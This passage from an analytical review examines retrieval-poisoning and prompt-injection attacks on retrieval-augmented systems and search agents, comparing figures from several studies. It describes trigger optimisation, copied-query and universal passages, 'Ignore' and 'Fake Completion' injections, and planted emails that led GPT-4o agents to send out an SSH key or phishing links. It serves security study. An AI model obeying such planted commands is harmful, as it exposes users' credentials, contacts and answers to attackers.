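One of those experiments bears on the assumption. Chang and colleagues took triggers optimised for the start of a passage and scattered the tokens at random through the text. If only the choice of tokens mattered, this would make no difference. With five of the eight embedding models, the planted passage still reached the top five for 80% to 91% of queries. The figure was 68% with the smallest Qwen3 model, 22% with Contriever and 6% with OpenAI's model. Additivity is thus a fair approximation for some models and a poor one for others. An attacker can still target OpenAI's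 model by running the search with the tokens in their final positions. When Chang and colleagues optimised a trigger for the end of the passage, the passage reached the top five for 60% of queries.

### How often the retriever returned the planted passage

The main retrieval test used one planted passage per query, the top five results and 100 queries per corpus. The embedding model was gte-modernbert-base, a small open model with 139 million parameters. Chang and colleagues report these retrieval rates, averaged over several runs of the search:

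| Corpus | Passages | 3-token trigger | 5-token trigger | 10-token trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 36,000 | 94.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 11.4% | 80.4% | 100.0% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 5.4 million | 10.2% | 62.4% | 99.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 7.0% | 48.8% | 98.6% |
| TREC-COVID (medicine) | 171,000 | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 87,000 | 1.8% | 16.6% | 77.5% |
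| MS MARCO (web search) | 8.8 million | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |
| Average of all 11 corpora | | 28.4% | 63.0% | 94.1% |

On HotpotQA, ten tokens were enough for every query, and the planted passage usually came first. Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by its position in the results, was 0.90. Retrieving fewer than five passages would therefore give a system little protection on this dataset.

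The paper's abstract claims "near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models". With ten tokens, the retrieval rate was at least 98% on seven of the 11 corpora and 97.8% on FiQA, a set of financial questions. The claim does not fit MS MARCO and ArguAna, where the planted passage missed the top five for about a quarter of queries. With around 15 tokens, retrieval on these two corpora typically exceeded 80%. Results on MS MARCO also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.6 percentage points.

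Chang and colleagues compared the eight embedding models on only one of the 11 corpora, FiQA, where the retrieval rate was 90% for OpenAI's model and 100% for the other seven. Every figure in that comparison is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten queries per model. The comparison shows that larger and commercial models are vulnerable to this attack, but it is not enough to rank them by how well they resist it.

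### Why some corpora are harder to attack

Corpus size is a poor guide to how hard a corpus is to attack. FEVER has more than 60 times as many passages as ArguAna, yet the ten-token trigger almost always succeeded on FEVER and succeeded only 77.5% of the time on ArguAna. Chang and colleagues attribute the differences to the competition level. On NFCorpus, where the attack never failed, the average level was about 0.64. On MS MARCO, it was 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. The comparison within MS MARCO is more convincing than the one between corpora because both groups of queries use the same corpus.

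Suppose the five best genuine passages for a query score 0.86, 0.84, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.75. With $k=5$, the competition level is 0.75, so a planted passage that scores 0.77 enters the top five and displaces the weakest genuine passage. Adding a million passages on other subjects, all scoring below 0.75, doesn't change this result, but adding one relevant passage that scores 0.80 raises the competition level to 0.78 and pushes the planted passage out of the top five.

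Adding passages can therefore raise the competition level but never lower it. The effect depends on how many of them are about the query. A company that stores 20 good documents on travel expenses is harder to attack on that subject than one that stores a single such document among millions of others.

This explanation is partly true by definition, since text is retrieved only if it scores above the competition level. The finding adds only that the attacker's own score does not rise enough to keep up with that level. Competition levels also depend on the embedding model, so a defender cannot assume that this study's value of 0.82 is safe for another system.

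ArguAna may also be hard because its queries are long. Each is a whole argument, averaging 193 words, and the task is to find a counterargument. Ten tokens may be too few to represent that much text, but they can cover most of the content of a HotpotQA question, which averages 17.6 words.

### Why copied questions did worse than in HijackRAG

Chang and colleagues describe copying the query as largely ineffective, with a retrieval rate of only about 20% on ArguAna. In HijackRAG, however, passages with copied questions filled all top five places on HotpotQA. HijackRAG planted five passages and Chang and colleagues planted one, but this difference cannot explain the HotpotQA result. Planting several passages helps mainly when some of them rank too low. On HotpotQA, all five scored higher than every genuine passage, so any one of them would have ranked first on its own.

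A limit on length explains more. Chang and colleagues compared copied queries and searched triggers at equal lengths of up to 20 tokens, so a copy of a longer query must be incomplete. On ArguAna, it would contain only about a tenth of the query. HijackRAG used the whole question. In Chang and colleagues' email tests, the copied questions were 11 to 20 tokens long and so were complete, and a single planted email reached the top five every time in most tasks.

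The two studies also used different retrievers and attack texts. HijackRAG mainly used versions of Contriever and selected hijack texts that already brought the passage closer to the question, while Chang and colleagues used a newer model and one fixed command. When they switched to Contriever and planted a single false statement, a copied question gave retrieval rates of 97% to 100% on three corpora. But false statements are already close to the question, so this test does not isolate the effect of the retriever. No experiment changes these factors one at a time. The results suggest that a complete copy of the question often works, and that a searched trigger is shorter and works better when the attack text is far off the subject.

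### When the attacker does not know the embedding model

The search for trigger text needs embeddings from the model the target system uses, or from one that behaves similarly. Chang and colleagues used FiQA to test what happens when an attacker optimises the trigger with one embedding model and the system retrieves with another.

| Model used by the target system | Retrieval rate with triggers from the seven other models |
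|---|---|
| Qwen family (four models) | 60% to 100% |
| gte-modernbert-base | 40% to 60% |
| Voyage | 30% to 60% |
| Contriever | 20% to 40% |
| OpenAI | 0% to 30% |

Chang and colleagues note that triggers transfer well within the Qwen family, but their full results show that triggers from outside the family also worked well against Qwen models. Triggers made with OpenAI's model worked most widely, with an average retrieval rate of 74% across the eight models, itself included, but triggers made with other models rarely worked against OpenAI's. For triggers from the smallest Qwen3 model against OpenAI's, the paper reports 10% in its discussion and 30% in its chart. With so few queries, neither number is precise. Still, the attack is "black-box" only in that the attacker does not need the model's parameters, and it usually requires a good guess about which model the system uses.

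The researchers who found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711), did not have this information. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail and files, and an outsider could add to that collection by sending an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the security group Aim Labs got its email retrieved. An ordinary email would have a single embedding and match only a narrow range of questions. The group therefore wrote a very long email for the system to cut into pieces, and introduced each piece as a guide to a different workplace subject, with the same instructions underneath. If an employee asked about any of these subjects, one piece was likely to be close to the question. Ravia says that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no retrieval rate and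 assumes for simplicity that Copilot uses embeddings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft completed a patch in May. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

### What the language models did with the command

Chang and colleagues next measured how often the single planted passage made a language model answer "Yes". They used open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families. They count 11 models, but their chart lists 12. They counted an attack as successful only if the system did not answer "Yes" without the planted passage.

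On HotpotQA, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 across the 12 models and averaged about 0.53. The ten-token trigger had a retrieval rate of 100% on this corpus, so the failures came from the language models. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that nearly any model "can be reliably hijacked" once the planted passage is in the top-k. On MS MARCO, the retriever returned the planted passage less often, but the average ASR was slightly higher, at about 0.55. These averages do not support the paper's suggestion that weaker retrieval made attacks on MS MARCO less successful.

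The study's best-known result comes from an email agent. Chang and colleagues took one employee's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public collection of real company emails, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten questions about it. They planted one email for each question. In the most serious test, the planted email was meant to make the system run a program that sent out an SSH key, which gives access to other computers. The system ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, either as a single agent or as a team of agents with separate roles.

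| How the command reached GPT-4o | Retrieval rate | ASR, single agent | ASR, team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed directly in the model's input | – | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Email with a copied question | 100% | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Email with a searched trigger | 100% | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Email with both | 100% | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The abstract's "over 80%" for the team of agents is 0.80 here, with a standard deviation of 0.07 over five runs. A single agent almost never ran the program. Chang and colleagues suggest the team ran it more often because the agent that runs code received the program from a teammate and never saw the email it came from. They did not test this explanation, and the wording of the attack text also differed between the two set-ups.

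Retrieval cannot explain the rise from 0.56 to 0.80 for the team, because the planted email reached the top five every time in both cases. The trigger may have affected how the model read the email, but with only ten questions, the difference could also be partly chance. The task mattered much more. The same GPT-4o agent followed an instruction to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92% to 99% of cases, but gave the forced answer "Yes" in at most 16%. In one failed attempt at the forced answer, the agent reported finding an email with instructions to say "Yes" and declined to give the user specific figures, so the user's question still went unanswered.

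The email tests also show that a searched trigger can survive some rewording. Chang and colleagues built each trigger from the user's question alone, but the agents often wrote their own, shorter search queries. The retrieval rate with searched triggers was still 98% to 100% in every task. When the question was copied in place of a searched trigger, the rate fell to 56% for GPT-4o in one task, where the attack text was long and instructed the agent to copy it into outgoing emails. In the agent logs they print, the rewritten queries kept to the subject of the original question, but a multi-hop sub-query can be about a person or place that the user never mentioned.

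## One planted instruction against a system that searches several times

Each additional search gives a planted passage another chance to reach the language model, but the search may also use a query the attacker did not prepare for, or retrieve genuine evidence.

### More searches, more exposure

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agentic RAG, argue that each retrieval step is a new opportunity for the system to encounter injected content. Suppose every search has the same probability $p$ of returning a planted passage, and the searches are independent of each other. The probability that at least one of $n$ searches returns it is then

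$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Number of searches | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |

The survey's formal description of an agent suggests another reason for concern. The agent has a working memory $M_t$, and each search adds the retrieved text $o_t$ to it:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{o_t\}$$

An injected instruction retrieved in the first search is still in the model's input at the fifth search, unless the system summarises or prunes its memory. The model could therefore follow the instruction at any later step, even if it did not at first. Mishra and colleagues add that an injected instruction can alter an agent's plan or make it use the wrong tool, so the damage may go beyond a wrong answer.

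The survey's only supporting number is a 90% success rate from five planted documents, cited to PoisonedRAG. But in that paper's main experiments, the planted documents contained false statements and the system searched only once. The attack success rate (ASR) was lower against an agent that could search repeatedly. PoisonedRAG therefore does not support the claim that repeated searching raises the risk.

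### When the searches differ

The formula above is misleading if the probability changes from one search to the next. With a separate probability $p_t$ for each search, it becomes

$$P = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t)$$

Suppose an attacker plants a passage that opens with the question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" In this invented example, a search returns the passage 95% of the time when it uses the full question and 5% of the time when it uses a sub-query.

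| How the system searches | $p_t$ | Probability of retrieving the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Once, with the full question | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| With the full question, then two sub-queries | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.955 |
| With three sub-queries only | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.14 |

The system that uses only sub-queries searches three times and is much less exposed than the system that searches once. Adding two sub-queries to the full question makes almost no difference. Exposure depends mostly on whether any of the queries resembles the text the attacker prepared for.

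For independent searches, putting the average probability into the simple formula understates exposure whenever the probabilities differ, because exposure for a given average is lowest when they are all equal. In the middle row, the three probabilities average 0.35, so the formula gives 0.73 instead of 0.955.

Dependence between searches usually lowers the exposure. An agent that keeps rephrasing the same query will keep getting similar results. If five searches with $p=0.20$ all succeed or all fail together, the exposure is 20%, compared with 67% if they were independent. Without any assumption about dependence, we know only that the exposure is at least the largest $p_t$ and at most the sum of all the $p_t$.

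### Why the risk may fall

A search with a rewritten query can fail to retrieve text that an attacker wrote for the original question. This happened with many copied questions in one of Chang and colleagues' email tasks. Searches with multi-hop sub-queries may fail to retrieve such text more often, because sub-queries can differ more from the original question.

Later searches may also reduce the effect of text that the system does retrieve. Choi and colleagues argue that an agent can compare a passage with its reasoning so far, discard the passage if it seems weakly relevant, and keep searching.

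A small model shows how much recovery could matter. Let $h_t$ be the probability that the agent is off course after search $t$. At each search, an agent that is on course goes off course with probability $a$, and an agent that is off course returns with probability $r$:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t(1-r) + (1-h_t)\,a$$

If the agent starts on course, with $a=0.20$ and $r=0.50$, the probability that it is off course is 20% after one search, 26% after two and 28% after three, then levels off at $a/(a+r)$, or about 29%. Without recovery ($r=0$), it climbs to 89% after ten searches, as in the simple formula.

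Whether the agent can recover depends on the command. If it obeys a command to print a phrase as its final answer, the run ends and no later search can correct the answer, so the agent can avoid the error only by ignoring the command when it reads it. A command that changes what the agent searches for lets the run continue, so the agent may still return to the user's question.

### Systems that loop, branch or skip the search

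In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested texts written for single-search systems on six systems with more elaborate designs. Their benchmark, RAG Security Bench, comes from a different team than HijackRAG. By default, it uses GPT-4o-mini, the Contriever retriever and the five passages with the highest cosine similarity, with 100 target questions for each category of attack.

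The six systems organise their searches differently:

- AAR is sequential. It retrieves and then answers, using a retriever adapted to work with language models.
- SuRe branches. It considers several candidate answers and summarises the retrieved passages for each.
- Adaptive-RAG is conditional. It estimates how complex the question is and chooses a retrieval method accordingly.
- IRCoT, RQ-RAG and FLARE loop between retrieval and writing. IRCoT alternates searches with reasoning steps, RQ-RAG refines its queries, and FLARE searches only when the model is unsure of what it is about to write.

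The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions for three kinds of planted text: false statements from the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, an injected instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and an injected instruction to refuse to answer.

| System | False statement | Instruction to give a wrong answer | Instruction to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AAR | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
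| SuRe | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| IRCoT | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| RQ-RAG | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| FLARE | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

IRCoT can search repeatedly, but its results are almost identical to those of a single search, probably because Natural Questions is not a multi-hop dataset. A search with the user's question can retrieve the planted text immediately, and there is little reason to search again. The same may be true of Adaptive-RAG, since a simple question doesn't require several searches. These results are therefore weak evidence of how repeated searching affects the attack when a question requires it.

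Refining the query did not consistently help either. With RQ-RAG, the instruction to give a wrong answer worked less often than with a single search, but the false statement worked more often. The comparison gives accuracy and ASR but no retrieval scores, so we cannot tell whether RQ-RAG failed to retrieve the planted instruction or retrieved it but did not follow it.

When the attacker planted the instruction to give a wrong answer, FLARE still answered 67% of questions correctly, compared with 2% for the single-search system. Zhang and colleagues attribute this resistance to FLARE skipping retrieval when the model's confidence in its answer is high, which keeps the planted text out of its input.

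Skipping a search protects FLARE from planted passages, but it also means missing genuine ones that could have corrected the model. On a version of Natural Questions to which Zhang and colleagues had added many correct passages, the same instruction rarely succeeded against any system except AAR. FLARE answered only 76% of those questions correctly, compared with 90% for the single-search system. FLARE's protection would probably weaken on questions about recent events or a company's internal documents, because the model would need to search for most of the answers.

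### Questions split into turns

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing rewritten queries by simulating a conversation. A language model split each target question from Natural Questions into sub-questions, which became successive turns. Before each search, the system rewrote the latest query using the whole conversation so far. Only the last turn counted towards the results, and the attacker had still written the planted texts for the original question.

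With GPT-4o-mini, both retrieval F1 and ASR fell:

| Planted text | F1, single question | F1, conversation | ASR, single question | ASR, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Instruction to give a wrong answer | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Instruction to refuse | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker attacks to the rewritten queries, and the lower F1 scores support this explanation. But retrieval probably doesn't fully explain the result for the instruction to give a wrong answer, because its F1 fell by 43% while its ASR fell by 82%. That instruction calls for a particular answer to the original question, so it may no longer seem to apply when the question in the last turn is worded differently. The earlier turns may also have given the model correct information. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

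The ASR of this instruction also varied across seven language models, from 0.02 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.29 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, although F1 was between 0.50 and 0.54 for all of them.

The refusal figures are harder to interpret. Three other attacks in the benchmark are supposed to make the system refuse any question containing a chosen phrase. In the conversations, all three had an F1 of 0.00, so the system retrieved practically none of their planted text, but their ASRs were between 0.20 and 0.73, depending on the model. The systems must often have refused for other reasons.

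With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the instruction to refuse had an ASR of 0.80, but the three attacks that retrieved almost nothing still had ASRs of 0.69 to 0.73. Most of the refusals behind the 0.80 would therefore probably have happened anyway. These categories of attack have different target questions, so subtracting one rate from the other would give only a rough estimate of the instruction's effect.

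### Injected instructions against multi-hop agents

KidnapRAG (July 2026) contains a more direct test. Choi and colleagues compared their own attack, which uses a chain of documents, with simpler attacks that try to produce the final answer directly. These baselines show how agents on multi-hop datasets respond to a planted command without such a chain.

Choi and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each of HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. The HotpotQA corpus had 5.2 million documents. They built the other two corpora from the paragraphs supplied with the validation questions, which gave 48,315 documents for MuSiQue and 125,760 for 2WikiMultihopQA. All systems used the dense retriever e5-large-v2.

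They tested four open models in two agent frameworks. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct ran in ReAct, where the agent could either search or finish. QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length before answering, ran in WebThinker. WebThinker is designed for such models and, in these tests, allowed up to ten searches, each returning five passages.

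The attacker first gave the question to the agent and observed its sub-queries, then planted five texts for each one that opened with that exact sub-query. Choi and colleagues did this for every attack so that differences in retrieval would not determine the results. This method also removes much of the protection that rewritten queries normally provide. The test therefore mainly measures how an agent responds to a command it has read, although the agent may write new sub-queries once planted text has changed what it reads.

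Four of the baselines used injected instructions to make the agent print a harmful phrase, which the paper omits. Naive inserts the command by itself. Ignore adds a line before the command telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and Fake Completion makes the original task look finished. Combined uses several such techniques together. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, in that order.

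| Model and framework | Naive | Ignore | Combined | Fake Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, ReAct | 0.11 / 0.31 / 0.33 | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.30 / 0.46 / 0.37 | 0.35 / 0.61 / 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ReAct | 0.05 / 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.16 / 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 |
| QwQ-32B, WebThinker | 0.01 / 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.18 / 0.08 |
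| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WebThinker | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.01 |

For Naive, Ignore and Combined, the highest ASR was 0.46 with Qwen2.5-32B, 0.21 with Llama-3.3-70B and 0.06 with the two reasoning models. The paper reports Fake Completion only in its appendix. It was the strongest of the four attacks on Qwen2.5-32B, with an ASR of up to 0.61, so the main results make that model look more resistant to a single command than it was.

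With only 100 questions per dataset, these figures are approximate. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.61 runs from 0.51 to 0.71. The highest figure for a reasoning model, 0.18 with QwQ-32B, comes from a single run, and the average over three runs was 0.12.

The best command also depended on the model. Fake Completion did well against Qwen2.5-32B but almost never worked on Llama-3.3-70B, where Ignore was the strongest. An attacker who does not know which model a system uses therefore cannot rely on the command that worked best on another model.

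These rates could have been low because the models tended to avoid printing harmful phrases, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with a short database command as the target. The four attacks had ASRs of up to 0.45 with Qwen2.5-32B, 0.21 with Llama-3.3-70B, 0.11 with QwQ-32B and 0.02 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. The highest rate fell with Qwen2.5-32B and changed little with the others, so the harmfulness of the phrase does not seem to be the main reason the attacks failed.

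The wording of the command may have put these baselines at a disadvantage. Choi and colleagues took the command from the last document in their own chain, where it applies only if the earlier steps of the chain appear in the agent's search history. They do not mention removing this condition for the baselines. If it remained, an agent that read the text carefully would have had a reason not to obey, and a command without the condition might have worked better.

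### Why the reasoning models obeyed less often

Both reasoning models ran in WebThinker and both other models ran in ReAct, so the difference in their results could come from the framework, from models trained to reason being better at recognising commands in retrieved text, or from both.

ReAct puts the retrieved text directly into the model's input. WebThinker uses another model, here Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to summarise the retrieved documents for the reasoning model. The summary may leave out the command, in which case it never reaches the reasoning model.

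A test with OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content, fits this explanation. Choi and colleagues ran it on each agent's recorded steps, up to and including the step that retrieved the document with the command. On HotpotQA, the tool flagged 100% of the ReAct records for the Naive, Ignore and Combined attacks, but only 8% to 30% of the WebThinker records. The harmful phrase may often have been missing from what the reasoning model read. Running all four models in both frameworks would show how much the model and the framework each contribute.

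Choi and colleagues also tested WebThinker when the attacker could not see its sub-queries. With QwQ-32B, the attack success rate of Fake Completion fell from 0.18 to 0.00 on MuSiQue and from 0.08 to 0.00 on 2WikiMultihopQA. We would expect this drop if rewritten queries fail to retrieve planted text. But the rates were already low and unstable, and some of the attacks based on false statements did slightly better when the attacker could not see the sub-queries.

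All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the agents searched fixed collections, not the live web. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested a current commercial model with a web search tool. Newer models may also follow planted commands, since in *DenialRAG* a direct instruction succeeded against GPT-5.2 more than 90% of the time.

### Wrong answers without the attacker's phrase

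Choi and colleagues' accuracy figures, which use their looser form of exact match, show that a low ASR does not mean the user got a correct answer. The examples below include PoisonedRAG and TopicAttack. TopicAttack gradually moves from the subject of the query to a command. The target is again the harmful phrase.

| Model | Dataset | Attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | ASR |
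|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | HotpotQA | TopicAttack | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2WikiMultihopQA | TopicAttack | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2WikiMultihopQA | Combined | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| QwQ-32B | 2WikiMultihopQA | PoisonedRAG | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| QwQ-32B | HotpotQA | Ignore | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

With TopicAttack on 2WikiMultihopQA, Llama-3.3-70B printed the attacker's phrase for only 1% of questions, but its accuracy fell by two thirds. At least 81% of its responses contained neither the correct answer nor the phrase. The attack worked well if the attacker's aim is only to make the system unreliable.

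One likely cause is that the five texts planted for each sub-query crowded genuine passages out of the results. An agent can ignore every command and still fail because it has not found the information it needs.

QwQ-32B's accuracy did not fall with Ignore, so that result needs a different explanation. If every search had returned only planted passages, the model would have had to answer from memory. It may instead have found genuine passages by writing new sub-queries that the attacker had not prepared for. The results don't include retrieval rates for these attacks, so we cannot tell how much of the apparent recovery came from searching and how much from the model's memory.

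### The orchid question

Choi and colleagues show in detail one failed Ignore attack on a ReAct agent running Qwen2.5-32B. The agent had to answer a HotpotQA question about whether *Broughtonia* and *Laeliocattleya* are both orchids.

The agent's first search returns a planted text containing a command to cancel its previous instructions and print the harmful phrase. The agent reads the command, but in its next thought it writes that it needs to focus on the original question, then searches for *Laeliocattleya*.

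Much the same happens when the planted text falsely states that *Broughtonia* is not a valid orchid and presents the harmful phrase as the correct response. The agent notes the conflicting information and again searches for *Laeliocattleya*.

Choi and colleagues chose this case to illustrate recovery, so it doesn't show how common recovery is. Across HotpotQA, Ignore succeeded against this model on 18% of questions, while accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.47. The model therefore left out the phrase much more often than it answered correctly.

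The orchid question also names both plants, so the agent can look up the second even if it learned nothing about the first. With the Namibian question, if the first search returns only planted text, the agent does not learn that the first president was Sam Nujoma, and it cannot search for his successor unless it remembers his name. This dependence on the first search may help explain why Naive had an ASR of 0.31 with Qwen2.5-32B on MuSiQue but only 0.11 on HotpotQA, where many questions are easier to answer without following every step. Choi and colleagues did not test this, but their own attack exploits an agent's need for a next query by supplying one.

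## Attracting searches the attacker has not seen: universal passages and altered retrievers

Choi and colleagues let the attacker watch an agent's sub-queries before planting any text. Real attackers would rarely have this advantage. An agent writes its later queries only after reading the results of earlier ones, so the attacker can't copy them in advance or search for trigger text that matches them.

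KidnapRAG handles searches the attacker has not seen by using documents that dictate the next query. An attacker could instead write a passage that matches many possible queries, or alter the retriever or the query so that a chosen passage ranks highly whatever the agent searches for.

### One passage for many queries

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for universal passages, which a dense retriever returns for a wide range of queries, including ones the attacker has never seen. Their attacker knows the retriever's parameters and has a sample of $n$ queries. The aim is a passage $a$ with the highest possible average similarity to the sample. Under a dot product, the passage's vector is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

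$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_Q(q_i)\cdot E_P(a) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_Q(q_i)\Big)\cdot E_P(a) = \bar{q}\cdot E_P(a)$$

A passage's average similarity to all the queries equals its similarity to their mean vector $\bar{q}$, so the attacker has a single target, as with one known query.

A high average does not guarantee that the passage reaches the top-k for every query. If all vectors have length one, the best possible average is the length of $\bar{q}$. This is 1 if all $n$ queries have the same vector, but only $1/\sqrt{n}$ if their vectors are all at right angles to each other (0.5 for four queries). One passage can therefore match many similar queries but not many unrelated ones, so Zhong and colleagues sort the sample into clusters of similar queries and make one passage for each cluster.

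In an invented example, an attacker expects queries A and B, with vectors (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), but not query C, with vector (−0.28, 0.96). A passage is retrieved for a query only if its score for that query is above 0.80.

| Planted passage | Query A | Query B | Query C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of query A | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Passage aimed at the mean of A and B, length one | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
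| Same direction, five times as long | 4.38 | 4.38 | 2.40 |

The retriever returns the copy only for query A, but it returns the passage aimed at the mean for both A and B. With a dot product, lengthening that passage's vector multiplies its scores for all three queries, so the retriever returns it for query C as well. With cosine similarity, the extra length would not change the scores.

### How well universal passages worked

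Zhong and colleagues made 50-token passages with HotFlip, the token-replacement method that PoisonedRAG's white-box attack also uses. The passages are mostly meaningless strings that contain some words related to the queries. They counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage reached the top 20, a looser cutoff than the top five used in most other experiments.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions test questions that the attacker had not seen.

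| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50 passages, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

Contriever was easier to attack than the other four retrievers, which, unlike Contriever, were trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages. These four include DPR, designed by Karpukhin and colleagues. With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, Zhong and colleagues reached a success rate of at least 50% against all five retrievers in the table.

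The reproduction confirms the overall pattern but not every number. Against Contriever-ms, a single passage succeeded on 48.4% of questions, not the 0.5% first reported, and Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original. The attack on the DPR model trained on Natural Questions was weaker than first reported. In their tests with known queries, Li and colleagues used at most 50 passages, so they did not check the claim about 500.

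Li and colleagues also used the mean vector instead of calculating separately for each query. This cut the time for one passage from about four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware. The faster version did about as well as the original code against the two Contriever models and usually better against the other three.

With Contriever, an attacker who used no HotpotQA questions still got at least one passage into the top 20 for 100% of them. This happened both with 50 passages made for Natural Questions and with 50 made for MS MARCO. Sub-queries are often short factual questions like those in Natural Questions, so the same passages would plausibly attract them too. But Zhong and colleagues ran one search per question, using the full question, and did not test an agent.

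If a universal passage suits sub-queries, it could have a similar chance of being retrieved in every search. Repeated searching would then increase exposure more than it does with a passage that copies the question, which has a high chance of retrieval in one search and a low chance in the others.

### Why these results may not carry over to commands

The success rates in the table are all for passages with no message. An injected instruction takes up part of the passage and moves its vector away from those of the queries. Zhong and colleagues came closest to testing this effect. They fixed a short conspiracy slogan at the start of each passage and optimised only the rest. Against Contriever, success on Natural Questions fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. The slogan was nine words long, and a full command might reduce success further, since the one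 Chang and colleagues used had about 60 words. Zhong and colleagues did not pass the retrieved passages to a language model.

Much of the success against Contriever depends on vector length. When Zhong and colleagues switched to cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, the success of 50 passages on Natural Questions fell from 99.4% to 0%, although the retriever also became less accurate on ordinary questions. PoisonedRAG found that the choice of similarity formula hardly mattered when passages contained a copy of the question. An attacker could optimise passages for cosine similarity from the start, but would then have to match the direction of the queries more closely.

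Li and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested attacks without any sample queries, aiming planted passages at the mean vector of the genuine passages. On two small corpora, they planted passages equal to 0.01% of the corpus, or about one to six passages. These reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries with both Contriever models, but the attack had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a newer retriever. In one of these corpora, the planted passages' vectors were about five times as long as genuine ones with Contriever (8.51 against 1.69), but only 8% longer with Dragon+.

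Universal passages also have to be made for the right retriever. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% when they moved passages between similar models and no success between different families. Li and colleagues repeated the test with seven retrievers, and most success rates were 0.0%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a universal-passage attack for comparison in *PIDP-Attack* and got a much weaker result on HotpotQA, even though they used Contriever with a dot product. They planted five passages, retrieved five and measured an F1 of 0.022, so at most about 11% of questions can have retrieved even one planted passage. Reaching the top five is harder than reaching the top 20, but this difference seems too small to explain the whole gap. The passages may also have been made differently. The 100% figure on HotpotQA is therefore not a safe estimate of what an attacker would achieve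 with a few passages.

### Guessing what users will ask

In *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker needs neither the retriever's parameters nor sample queries. The attacker plants one document in ordinary prose that contains false claims but no commands.

The attack starts from a genuine document, such as a medical article. A language model lists the document's facts, changes one or more of them, and writes questions that different readers, from novices to experts, might ask. It works some of these questions into the false version. The attacker then revises that version repeatedly, using substitutes for the real system's retriever and language model to estimate whether the system would retrieve the document and base its answer on it.

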